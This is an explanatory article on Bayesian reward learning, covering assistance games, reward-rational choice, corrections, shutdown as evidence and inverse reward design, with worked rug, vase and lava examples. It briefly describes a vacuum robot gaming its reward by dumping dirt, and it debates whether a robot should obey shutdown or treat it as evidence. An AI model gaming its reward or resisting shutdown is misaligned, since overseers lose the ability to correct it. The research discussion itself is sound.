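# Learning the intended reward from human feedback as evidence: Bayesian updating from written rewards, corrections and shutdown

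## Rewards, beliefs and Bayes' rule

Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can learn what people want from what they write, say and do. Papers in the field call the machine "the robot", whether it is a mechanical arm or a program, and the person it serves "the human". The field grew out of reinforcement learning, where a designer supplies a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that maximises it. Reward learning is motivated by the suspicion that the designer's score is wrong. In the Bayesian version, the robot keeps a probability distribution over the rewards the person might intend, and updates it whenever the person does something informative.

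### A reward built from features

Reinforcement learning usually models the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A state describes the world at one moment. The robot takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the robot receives a reward. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

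Much of the literature restricts the reward to a weighted sum:

r = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Here φ lists measurable features of what happened, and θ, the reward parameter, lists the weight the person puts on each. For a household robot that has to reach a door across a room with a rug in the middle, the features could be whether it reaches the door, how many steps it takes and how many squares of rug it crosses. Weights of 10, −1 and −2.5 describe a person who would rather the robot take two extra steps than cross one square of rug.

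In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) defend the linear form because people can read the weights and any nonlinearity can go into the features. They also note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference between trajectories, so only the direction of θ matters.

People who write a reward by hand often get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure of the purpose we put into a machine we cannot easily interrupt. It also gives an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever, even though its owner wanted a clean floor. A designer who picks sensible features still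 has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as a task where that is hard to do explicitly.

Muslimani and colleagues measured how hard it is to tune a reward by hand. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, saw which clip in each pair a domain expert preferred, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. As feedback on their weights, five participants saw only the return each clip received, and their agents landed on the pad 20% of the time on average. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's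 preferences, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time.

The groups are tiny and the standard errors are large (0.20 and 0.18). The unaided group's results are consistent with one person's reward working nearly always and the other four people's almost never. But the participants were specialists who each changed the weights about 50 times, and the researchers had already chosen the features for them. Even with these advantages, the reward a designer writes down, called the proxy reward, can miss the intended one.

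### Updating a belief

If nobody can write θ down reliably, the robot can treat it as an unknown quantity and hold a belief about it. Let b(θ) be the probability that the robot gives to each candidate θ before it observes something (the prior), and b'(θ) the probability afterwards (the posterior). Bayes' rule connects them:

b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) P(observation | θ)

The last factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a person would act as observed if θ were what they intended. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the robot divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

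Suppose the household robot considers two hypotheses, each with probability 0.5. Either the person is protective of the rug, with the weights above, or the person is indifferent to it, with a weight of 0 in place of −2.5. The robot then sees the person walk around the rug. A protective person would do that with probability 0.9, and an indifferent person, who might have other reasons, with probability 0.3. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which sum to 0.60. Dividing each product by 0.60 gives 0.75 for "protective" and 0.25 for "indifferent". A second, independent walk around the rug would raise the probability of "protective" to 0.9, because each walk triples its odds. If both kinds of person were equally likely to walk around the rug, the robot's belief would not change.

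All of the substantive assumptions are in the likelihood, a model of how people behave. It usually assumes a noisily rational human, who picks better options more often but not always. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building task to show that small differences in this model can matter a good deal when the prior favors the wrong reward.

A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and there are two possible target shapes. The first needs the next block at the side. The second needs a block at the side and another on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A perfectly reliable builder working alone would make this move with probability 1 for the first shape and 1/2 for the second, so Bayes' rule raises a prior of b on the first shape to 2b/(1 + b). If the robot starts at 0.3, it ends at 0.46,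 still favours the second shape, and builds the wrong one. The human has no better move, because a block on top would rule out the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome this limit by changing the likelihood so that the robot treats each move as chosen partly to inform it.

### When a belief acts like a single reward

A robot with a belief about the reward often behaves just like a robot with one fixed reward, so having a belief does not necessarily make it more cautious.

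Say the household robot can learn nothing more and has two routes to the door. The short one takes four steps and crosses two squares of rug; the long one takes seven steps and avoids it. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Route | Indifferent person | Protective person | Expected, belief 0.5/0.5 | Expected, 0.75 on "protective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Long | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

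At even odds the robot crosses the rug, and after watching the person it goes round, so the update changed its behaviour. But the robot needed only the average weights to make either choice, not the full distribution. At even odds these averages are 10, −1 and −1.25, and a robot that treated them as certain would compute the same values, 3.5 and 3, and also cross the rug.

The reason is a line of algebra. For any policy π, write Φ(π) for the total of each feature that the policy is expected to produce, discounted where necessary. The expected return for a known θ is θ·Φ(π). Averaged over the belief, it becomes

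E[θ·Φ(π)] = E[θ]·Φ(π)

because Φ(π) depends on the robot and the world and does not vary with θ. Ranking policies by expected reward is therefore the same as ranking them by the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for any reward defined on states, whether or not it is linear in some smaller set of features: the value of a fixed policy is always a linear function of the list of state rewards, so the expectation passes through.

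Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with office supplies. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot begins with a uniform belief over θ between 0 and 1. The person can make two items, and by assumption makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot spreads its belief evenly over the range from 0 to 1/3, whose mean is 1/6. It can then produce 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. At θ = 1/6, these options are worth 75, 15 and 50, so the robot makes 90 staples, as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

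Rescaling a single reward doesn't change the robot's choice, as Shi and Knox note, but rescaling one of several hypotheses in a belief can. Doubling all the protective person's weights leaves that person's ranking of the routes unchanged, but the averages at even odds become 4 for the short route and 4.5 for the long one, so the robot now takes the long route. The designer therefore has to build into the prior an assumption about how strongly each hypothetical person cares relative to the others, which can't be derived from a theorem.

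The equivalence fails if the robot can still learn. Suppose it assigns probability 0.75 to "protective" and can stop and ask. If the answer is truthful, it will take the short route for an indifferent person and the long one for a protective person. Its expected reward is then 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.75, against 3 without asking, so the question is worth up to 0.75. Asking is worth nothing to a robot certain of the mean weights, because no answer could change its choice. The algebra fails because the answer makes the robot's route depend on the true θ, so Φ is no longer independent of θ. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to shutdown. A person who can switch the robot off is a source of further information, which gives an uncertain robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

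A risk-averse robot also doesn't choose actions by their mean reward alone. If it maximises its worst-case reward, it would take the long route even at 50-50 odds, because the short one might be worth only 1. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a belief this way, to plan cautiously around errors in a written reward. If a robot is not risk-averse and has no prospect of learning more, the spread of its belief doesn't affect which actions it chooses, though it may be useful to an engineer.

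### From inverse reinforcement learning to the assistance game

Work on inferring rewards from behaviour predates the Bayesian approach. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that picks the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

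Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole set of candidate rewards. In one of their examples, an expert's policy makes sense if any one of three states has a high reward, and the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal which. They therefore treated each of the expert's actions as evidence and estimated a posterior over rewards. This let them drop the assumption that the expert never errs and make use of prior knowledge. For instance, a designer who expects most states to be worth almost nothing can choose a prior concentrated near zero. They also showed that Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under one such prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The posterior is too complicated to compute exactly, so they sampled from it. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's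 algorithm did.

In all of this the robot watches and the expert ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people do not teach that way. Someone making coffee efficiently shows very little about where the spare beans are. (Nor should a robot that infers a desire for coffee start to want coffee; it should want the person to have some.) They recast the problem as a game, which later papers call an assistance game. It consists of:

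- a set of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and the probabilities with which joint actions lead from state to state;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, with a reward function that θ completes;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor.

At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees it. Both the human and the robot see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, the human's. This gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach the robot, though neither learning nor teaching is programmed as a goal.

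The office supplies example illustrates the second point. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if working alone. Making one of each earns 0.02 less reward, but it leads the robot to produce 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so no other history is needed. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe finding such a pair exactly as intractable in general. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports only a few earlier small-scale studies, with around ten or fewer possible reward parameters and toy goals such as collecting lemons.

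### The views in dispute

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) takes the Bayesian idea furthest. It treats a person's decision to turn the robot off as evidence about θ, like any other choice, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do had a very low reward.

The opposing view treats shutdown as a command that the robot should obey whatever it believes about θ, because those beliefs can be wrong. The best-known source of this view is a 2015 paper by Soares and others on corrigibility, the property of accepting outside correction. In slides titled *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the core of the paper's definition, which requires the system to at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.

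A more practical challenge is that, as Jeon and colleagues concede, the full belief update is often intractable and many systems compute only the single θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Muslimani and colleagues describe the same practice as standard for learning from comparisons between trajectories. In the room with the rug, such a system would conclude after one observation that the person is protective, since 0.9 exceeds 0.3. It would take the long route, as the Bayesian robot does with a belief of 0.75, but it would have no reason to ask.

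## The first view: every human act is a choice that reveals the reward

For years researchers used a different algorithm for each kind of feedback, such as demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, or a hand pushing the robot's arm, and nobody had spelled out how a robot might learn a reward from being switched off. Jeon and colleagues argued that a single likelihood covers most of these cases. They treat whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people tend to choose options that turn out well under the intended reward. They call such an act a reward-rational choice.

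If they are right, a designer who wants a robot to learn from a new kind of behaviour only has to specify what else the person could have done and what each of those options would have meant for the robot. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward. As an example of feedback that doesn't exist yet, Jeon and colleagues imagine asking someone which stretch of a robot's trajectory was the best. The options are all the stretches of the same length, and each option's meaning is simply that stretch, which is enough to derive the likelihood.

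### The choice set and the grounding

The choice set, C, contains everything the person could have done. Sometimes the robot displays the whole set, as when it plays two trajectories and asks which is better. More often the set is implicit. Someone who demonstrates a task, for example, could have demonstrated any trajectory. The robot then benefits from that person's search through more options than anyone could list, but the designer has to guess what was in the set and may guess wrong.

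The reward is a function of trajectories, so a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. The grounding, ψ, maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over several. If a person can switch off a robot halfway through a task, ψ maps pressing the button to the robot's trajectory so far followed by staying still until time runs out, and maps not pressing it to the trajectory the robot was about to complete.

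With C and ψ in place, the probability that a person whose intended reward has parameter θ picks option c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β r_θ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r_θ(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, its expected reward takes the place of r_θ(ψ(c)). The rationality coefficient β says how reliably the person picks the better option: at 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same number to every option multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the units of reward.

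### Why an exponential

Many formulas would give better options a higher probability. Jeon and colleagues derive this one from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for a good enough option instead of holding out for the best.

Write r(c) for the reward of option c and p(c) for the probability that the person picks it. A satisficing person falls short of the best available reward by some average amount ε:

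Σ p(c) r(c) = max r − ε

With three or more options, many different distributions usually meet this condition. The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing among them: take the one with the largest entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), because it is the most spread out and so adds no further assumption about the person. To find it, attach a multiplier β to the condition on average reward and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

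−log p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + λ = 0

This gives p(c) = exp(λ − 1) exp(β r(c)). The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option, so dividing by the sum over options cancels it. The result is the likelihood above, where β is the multiplier that enforces the person's standard of "good enough".

If the options are not all equally good, each ε corresponds to exactly one β, because the average reward always increases with β (the slope is the variance of the reward under p). A person who always gets the highest available reward has ε = 0 and infinite β. A person whose shortfall equals that of a random chooser has β = 0. A larger shortfall gives a negative β, meaning the person tends to pick worse options.

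The derivation supports less than it seems to, because with only two options of unequal reward, ε alone fixes both probabilities without any need for maximum entropy, and any behaviour fits the formula for some β. The substantive assumption is that β stays the same across choices and candidate rewards. With β = 1, a person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time and loses 0.27 on average. If the rewards differ by 5, the person errs 0.7% of the time and loses about 0.03. These average losses are different values of ε. A person with a constant ε of 0.27 would still err about 5% of the time when the difference was 5. Both people err less when more is at stake, but the exponential model with constant β makes costly mistakes much rarer, so a robot that relies on it draws stronger conclusions from what people do. Jeon and colleagues also point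 out that the same model is widespread in psychology and economics, which is a separate reason for using it.

### What each kind of feedback is a choice between

The table gives the choice set and grounding for the main kinds of feedback.

| What the person does | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory the robot could follow | Each trajectory stands for itself |
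| Corrects the robot by pushing it | Every possible push | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | A random pick from the trajectories consistent with the instruction |
| Praises or punishes | Praise, punishment | Praise: what the robot did. Punishment: what the person expected it to do |
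| Writes a reward | Every reward the designer could have written | The behaviour that reward produces in the training environment |
| Leaves the world in some state | Every state the world could be in | A random pick from the human histories that end in that state |
| Turns the robot off | Off, do nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the trajectory the robot was about to complete |

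The rows for comparisons and demonstrations restate earlier methods, whereas the new treatment lets a robot infer more from instructions. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. But if the person had wanted it to stay still, saying so would have scored better under the intended reward. The robot can therefore infer that standing still is probably not the aim. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their likelihood for instructions is equivalent to a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model.

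Praise and punishment are harder to fit. The obvious approach is to treat them as numbers for the robot to maximise. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treated them as evidence instead. Suppose a trainer's "right" or "wrong" matches the truth with probability q, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. They put the probability that the action is optimal at

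q^Δ / (q^Δ + (1 − q)^Δ)

With q = 0.8 and Δ = 2, that is 0.94. They compared this method with methods that convert the labels into rewards, using a simulated trainer and small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, where 0 is the score of a learner without feedback. The usual method of adding the labels to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. But when the trainer gave labels only half the time and 80% of them were correct, one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 while theirs scored 0.13.

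A label of this kind depends only on the action, but real trainers' feedback also depends on how the learner behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. After each step, the participant moved a slider between −50 (a scolding and a mild shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was pre-programmed. In its first two runs, it walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the safe detour. The first step of that run received an average score of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the same detour and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

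Jeon and colleagues cite this work as their reason for grounding punishment in the trajectory the person expected. The experiment shows that the same step can earn praise or punishment depending on what came before it, but not that people compare the dog with its own past. If they did, a dog that repeated its earlier detour should have received neutral feedback, because it did what its record predicted. The feedback was clearly negative. Perhaps the participants expected some improvement. The robot usually can't observe what a person expected, so a designer who uses this row of the table also has to supply a theory of expectations.

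The row on the state of the world covers evidence that requires no deliberate feedback. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room. The robot calculates the likelihood of an intact vase under a given θ by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would have broken this one on many of her likely routes, so the intact vase is evidence that she did care.

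In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the robot spared the vase. In another room, where its written reward was zero everywhere, it saw two apples in a basket near some trees and went on to harvest apples. The robot failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would reasonably have taken. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she valued it, so the robot learned almost nothing about vases and walked through it. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot hand-coded features and full knowledge of how its world worked, assumptions they call unrealistic.

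To fit this case into their own scheme, Jeon and colleagues changed the likelihood. The original likelihood weights each history that ends in a state by how probable it is. Their version averages the reward of all those histories and puts the average into the exponential, so a history that no sensible person would have chosen counts as much as a likely one. They acknowledge that the two versions are not equivalent. The single formalism therefore uses a new model of the evidence here, and the experiments with vases and apples tested only the original.

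### Combining signals

A robot in use for a few months may receive a written reward, some corrections and a shutdown. If the signals are independent of each other once θ is known, their joint likelihood is a product:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = P(c₁ | θ) × P(c₂ | θ) × … × P(cₙ | θ)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. The robot gets the same posterior whether it multiplies all the factors into its prior at once or updates after each signal, in any order.

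This example returns to the household robot and the rug, with simpler numbers. Crossing the rug earns 2 − w, where w is an unknown penalty, going round earns 1 and stopping earns 0. The robot assigns probability 0.80 to w = 0, 0.15 to w = 2 and 0.05 to w = 6. Let β = 1.

The robot's designer wrote a reward for a room with no rug. In that room, the reward produces the same behaviour, worth the same amount, whatever w is. The likelihood is therefore equal for all three values of w, and the robot's belief doesn't change. If the robot took the written reward literally, it would conclude that rugs don't matter, but here it concludes only that the designer wasn't thinking about them.

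Now it enters a room with a rug. The average of w under its belief is 0.6, so crossing the rug has an expected reward of 1.4. Going around has a reward of 1, so it heads for the rug. The person pushes it onto the route around the rug. For simplicity, we assume the choice set contains only these two routes. The probability of the push is then e / (e + exp(2 − w)), which is 0.269 if w is 0 and 0.993 if w is 6.

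A few days later, a box blocks the way around the rug. The robot can cross the rug or wait, and crossing still has a positive expected reward under its belief, so it heads for the rug. The person turns it off at the rug's edge. The person was choosing between stopping the robot, worth 0, and letting it cross, worth 2 − w, so the probability of "off" is 1 / (1 + exp(2 − w)).

| Penalty w | Prior | P(push given w) | Belief after the push | P(off given w) | Belief after the shutdown |
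|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.269 | 0.575 | 0.119 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.731 | 0.293 | 0.500 | 0.424 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.133 | 0.982 | 0.377 |
| Expected reward of crossing | 1.40 | | 0.62 | | −1.11 |

After the push, the robot prefers the way round because its expected reward for crossing is 0.62, less than the 1 it gets for going round. After the shutdown, it would rather wait than cross, even when there is no other way. Much of this preference for waiting comes from the earlier push. With the shutdown alone, the expected reward of crossing would have been −0.03, and the robot would have only slightly preferred to wait. The robot will also apply what it learned in other rooms, although neither act was an instruction about rugs in general.

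The most probable value of w after the push is still 0. A robot that kept only that value would head for the rug again and need another push.

The independence assumption matters most when signals come close together. Suppose the person's hand slips and the push arrives as two shoves a second apart. The robot counts one reason twice, multiplying by the same likelihood each time, and lowers the probability that w = 0 to 0.31, whereas a single push would have left it at 0.575. Similarly, if a person corrects a robot all afternoon because of one mistaken idea about what it is doing, the robot treats every correction as new evidence.

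### How much each kind of feedback contributes

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the product with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. They represent the possible weights with 1,371 points and let β go to infinity, which turns each likelihood into a constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. (In the rug example, the push would then rule out w = 0 altogether.) A written reward that works in two training scenes leaves many candidates, some of which bring the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. An improved trajectory from the person eliminates some of these. One comparison eliminates the rest of these, so every remaining candidate leads to the right movement in all four scenes. This is a single example with error-free answers, so it shows that the kinds of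 feedback can complement each other but not how often they do.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the same framework for a more systematic comparison in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They measure how much of the space of rewards remains possible after each kind of feedback from a perfectly reliable teacher. In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest candidates, because a demonstration ranks above every alternative from the same starting point, while a comparison, a correction or a stop adds only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because a teacher can use them to rank any two trajectories. Stops did worst in both cases. Larian and colleagues prove that a stop can constrain only the weights of features found along the trajectory it interrupted, so a shutdown at the edge of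 the rug gives the robot information about the rug but not about the vase in the corner.

Stops are therefore narrow, but they can still be useful. In simulated rooms with lava, the robot learned more from stops than from comparisons when the researchers picked queries at random. The stops came just before the robot entered the lava, which carried by far the largest penalty, whereas the two random trajectories in a comparison seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

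Larian and colleagues also prove a general version of the point about the rugless room. If a second environment lets trajectories differ in ways that the first does not, even unlimited feedback in the first leaves at least one wrong reward that feedback in the second could rule out. In the rug example, this means the robot has to see people act in a room with a rug.

Others have tested whether combining kinds of feedback helps a robot learn when feedback is limited and noisy. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of groups of similar situations. It related these to choice sets and groundings, but trained a separate reward for each kind and pooled the results. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) applied the product formula itself, through an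 approximation, to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Its likelihood for a stop differs from the one in the table, which the product allows because its factors don't have to share a form. In *MAVRL*, the chance that the person intervenes grows as the robot's mistakes accumulate.

Learning from all four kinds of feedback together scored between 93.5 and 100 on six tasks, where 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. The combination equalled or beat the best single kind on four of the tasks. On one grid task it scored 95.3 against 78.3 for the best single kind, but in Lunar Lander it scored 93.5 against 115.7 for demonstrations alone. Joint inference also did substantially better than averaging separately learned rewards, which can have different scales. When one kind of simulated feedback was noisier than the learner assumed, the other kinds largely made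 up for it, unless the noisy kind was demonstrations.

Part of the benefit came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount fixed, a combination still matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous-control tasks, but in the grid worlds one informative kind often beat a mixture. Both projects used only simulated feedback, and in Baur and colleagues' main experiments the learner knew how noisy the simulated people were. These results are good evidence that the mathematics extends to larger problems, but the simulations can't show whether real corrections and shutdowns have the likelihoods in the table.

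### What the choice of feedback reveals

The product formula leaves out the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. Someone who can both push the robot and turn it off has to choose between the two, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this choice, which they call the meta-choice, is itself evidence about the reward. Having this choice also breaks the assumption of independence, because what a person does with one kind of feedback depends on which others were available. The assumption is safer during training, when the robot asks for one kind at a time.

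They model the person as choosing in two stages. Let C₁, …, Cₙ be the choice sets of the available kinds of feedback. The probability of using kind i is

P(Cᵢ | θ) ∝ exp(β₀ × expected reward from using kind i)

The expectation allows for the person's errors within that kind of feedback, and β₀ measures how well they choose between kinds. The robot gets the probability of a particular act by multiplying P(Cᵢ | θ) by the ordinary likelihood of that act within Cᵢ.

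Suppose that, in the room where a box blocks the way round, the person could also have pushed the robot onto a path across one corner of the rug, worth 1 − w/2, and let β₀ = 1. If w is 6, using the switch is worth −0.07 on average and pushing is worth −2.24, because even the corner does damage. The person would then use the switch with probability 0.90. If w is 0 or 2, the two kinds of feedback are worth about the same, so the probability is close to one half. After the person uses the switch, a robot that takes the unused push into account assigns a probability of 0.520 to the severe penalty, compared with 0.377, as before, for a robot that ignores it.

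Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with a goal and a patch of lava. A simulated person could correct the robot's path or turn it off, and chose between them according to the two-stage formula. One robot learned only from the act itself, while the other also considered the kind of feedback the person had not chosen. In one layout every available correction led through the lava, so turning the robot off was the best response, and the second robot became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout a correction was better. Because the person had redirected the robot when they could have turned it off, the second robot inferred that reaching the goal was worth a lot.

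The researchers then measured how much reward each robot lost in new layouts. With β₀ = 0, the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, and the two robots did equally well. As β₀ rose, the robot that used the meta-choice did better than the other. Because the simulated person followed the same formula that this robot assumed, the experiment measures how much information the choice could carry. People may choose the switch for other reasons, for example because a heavy arm is hard to push. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding the person's effort to the model but did not include it in the experiment.

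They checked what happens when the robot has the wrong β₀. If the person's true value was 2.5 or more, errors in the robot's estimate barely changed its belief. If the person was really choosing between kinds of feedback at random, a robot that treated the choice as evidence formed a badly distorted belief and lost more reward. They recommend dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback, which leaves the robot with the simpler product.

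## A written reward as evidence

A reward written for a room without a rug gave the robot no information about rugs. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) turned this observation into a method. The robot treats the proxy reward as evidence about the intended one and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. Alice never considered lava, so the value her reward gives it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it. A second reward, identical except for a heavy penalty on lava, would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested, so the reward she wrote is no evidence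 about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

### The likelihood of a proxy

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, where "good" means good by the intended reward:

P(proxy | θ, training environment) ∝ exp(β θ·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the feature totals a robot following the proxy would produce on average in the training environment, so θ·φ̃ is the expected true reward of that behaviour. The coefficient β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.

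The numbers in the proxy matter only through the behaviour they produce. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava total in φ̃ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava, however much the robot learns about grass.

### The sum over proxies

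To turn the right-hand side into a probability, the robot has to divide it by the sum of the same expression over every proxy the designer might have written. This sum depends on θ, so it affects what the robot learns.

Suppose Alice's test ground has a dirt route and a shorter grass route. A person who dislikes grass values the dirt route at 2 and the grass route at 0. A person who doesn't mind grass values the dirt route at 2 and the grass route at 3. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. With β = 1, the numerator is e² for both people, so the probability of her proxy differs between them only because of the sum in the denominator. If half of all possible proxies produce each route, Alice's proxy is 3.3 times as probable for the person who dislikes grass as for the person who doesn't mind it. If 90% of proxies produce the dirt route, it is only 1.3 times as probable, because a careless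 designer who preferred the grass route would often have written a proxy that produces the dirt route.

The sum takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what each proxy would make it do. Six features with ten possible values per weight give a million proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the robot draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each and sums over the sample. They found that it helped to include the candidate θ itself in the sample, as if the designer could have written down exactly what she meant.

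The second approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies. The robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment, records the feature totals, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if β expert demonstrations had produced those totals. A larger β represents more trust in the designer. This method is simpler, but it ignores how many proxies lead to each route. In Alice's two-route example, it gives a ratio of 3.3 in both cases, which overstates the evidence when nearly every proxy produces the dirt route.

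### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. Their training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and their test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. One robot optimised the proxy literally. The others used one of the two approximations to infer a belief about the intended reward from the proxy, then planned for the worst case under that belief. The researchers counted how often each robot entered lava.

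In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that detected lava, but the proxy gave it an arbitrary weight. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. Alice's reward might have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot headed for squares that both identified as the target.

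Two harder versions removed the lava detector. The robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, and in the other she trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and based the reward on its output.

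The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one. They did nearly as well with the raw numbers as with a lava detector, because many linear rewards match on dirt, grass and the target but differ on lava. Some of them give lava a very low reward. All the robots did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava square as the target.

The experiment was a proof of concept with simulated designers and linear rewards. The unfamiliar terrain in the tests was always harmful, so a robot that avoided anything it hadn't seen in training might have scored just as well without any model of the designer. The experiment didn't include such a robot for comparison.

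### Why the belief is not enough

The robots avoided lava because of both their beliefs and the way they planned. As the algebra earlier showed, a robot that maximises expected reward acts on the mean reward alone, and the mean can make lava look harmless. Suppose the robot thinks the reward for crossing some new terrain is equally likely to be −9, 0 or 9. Leaving that reward aside, a shortcut over the terrain is worth 5, and the familiar route is worth 2.

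| Route | Terrain harmful | Terrain neutral | Terrain valuable | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −4 | 5 | 14 | 5 | −4 |
| Familiar route | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut. The risk-averse robot compares the worst cases and takes the familiar route.

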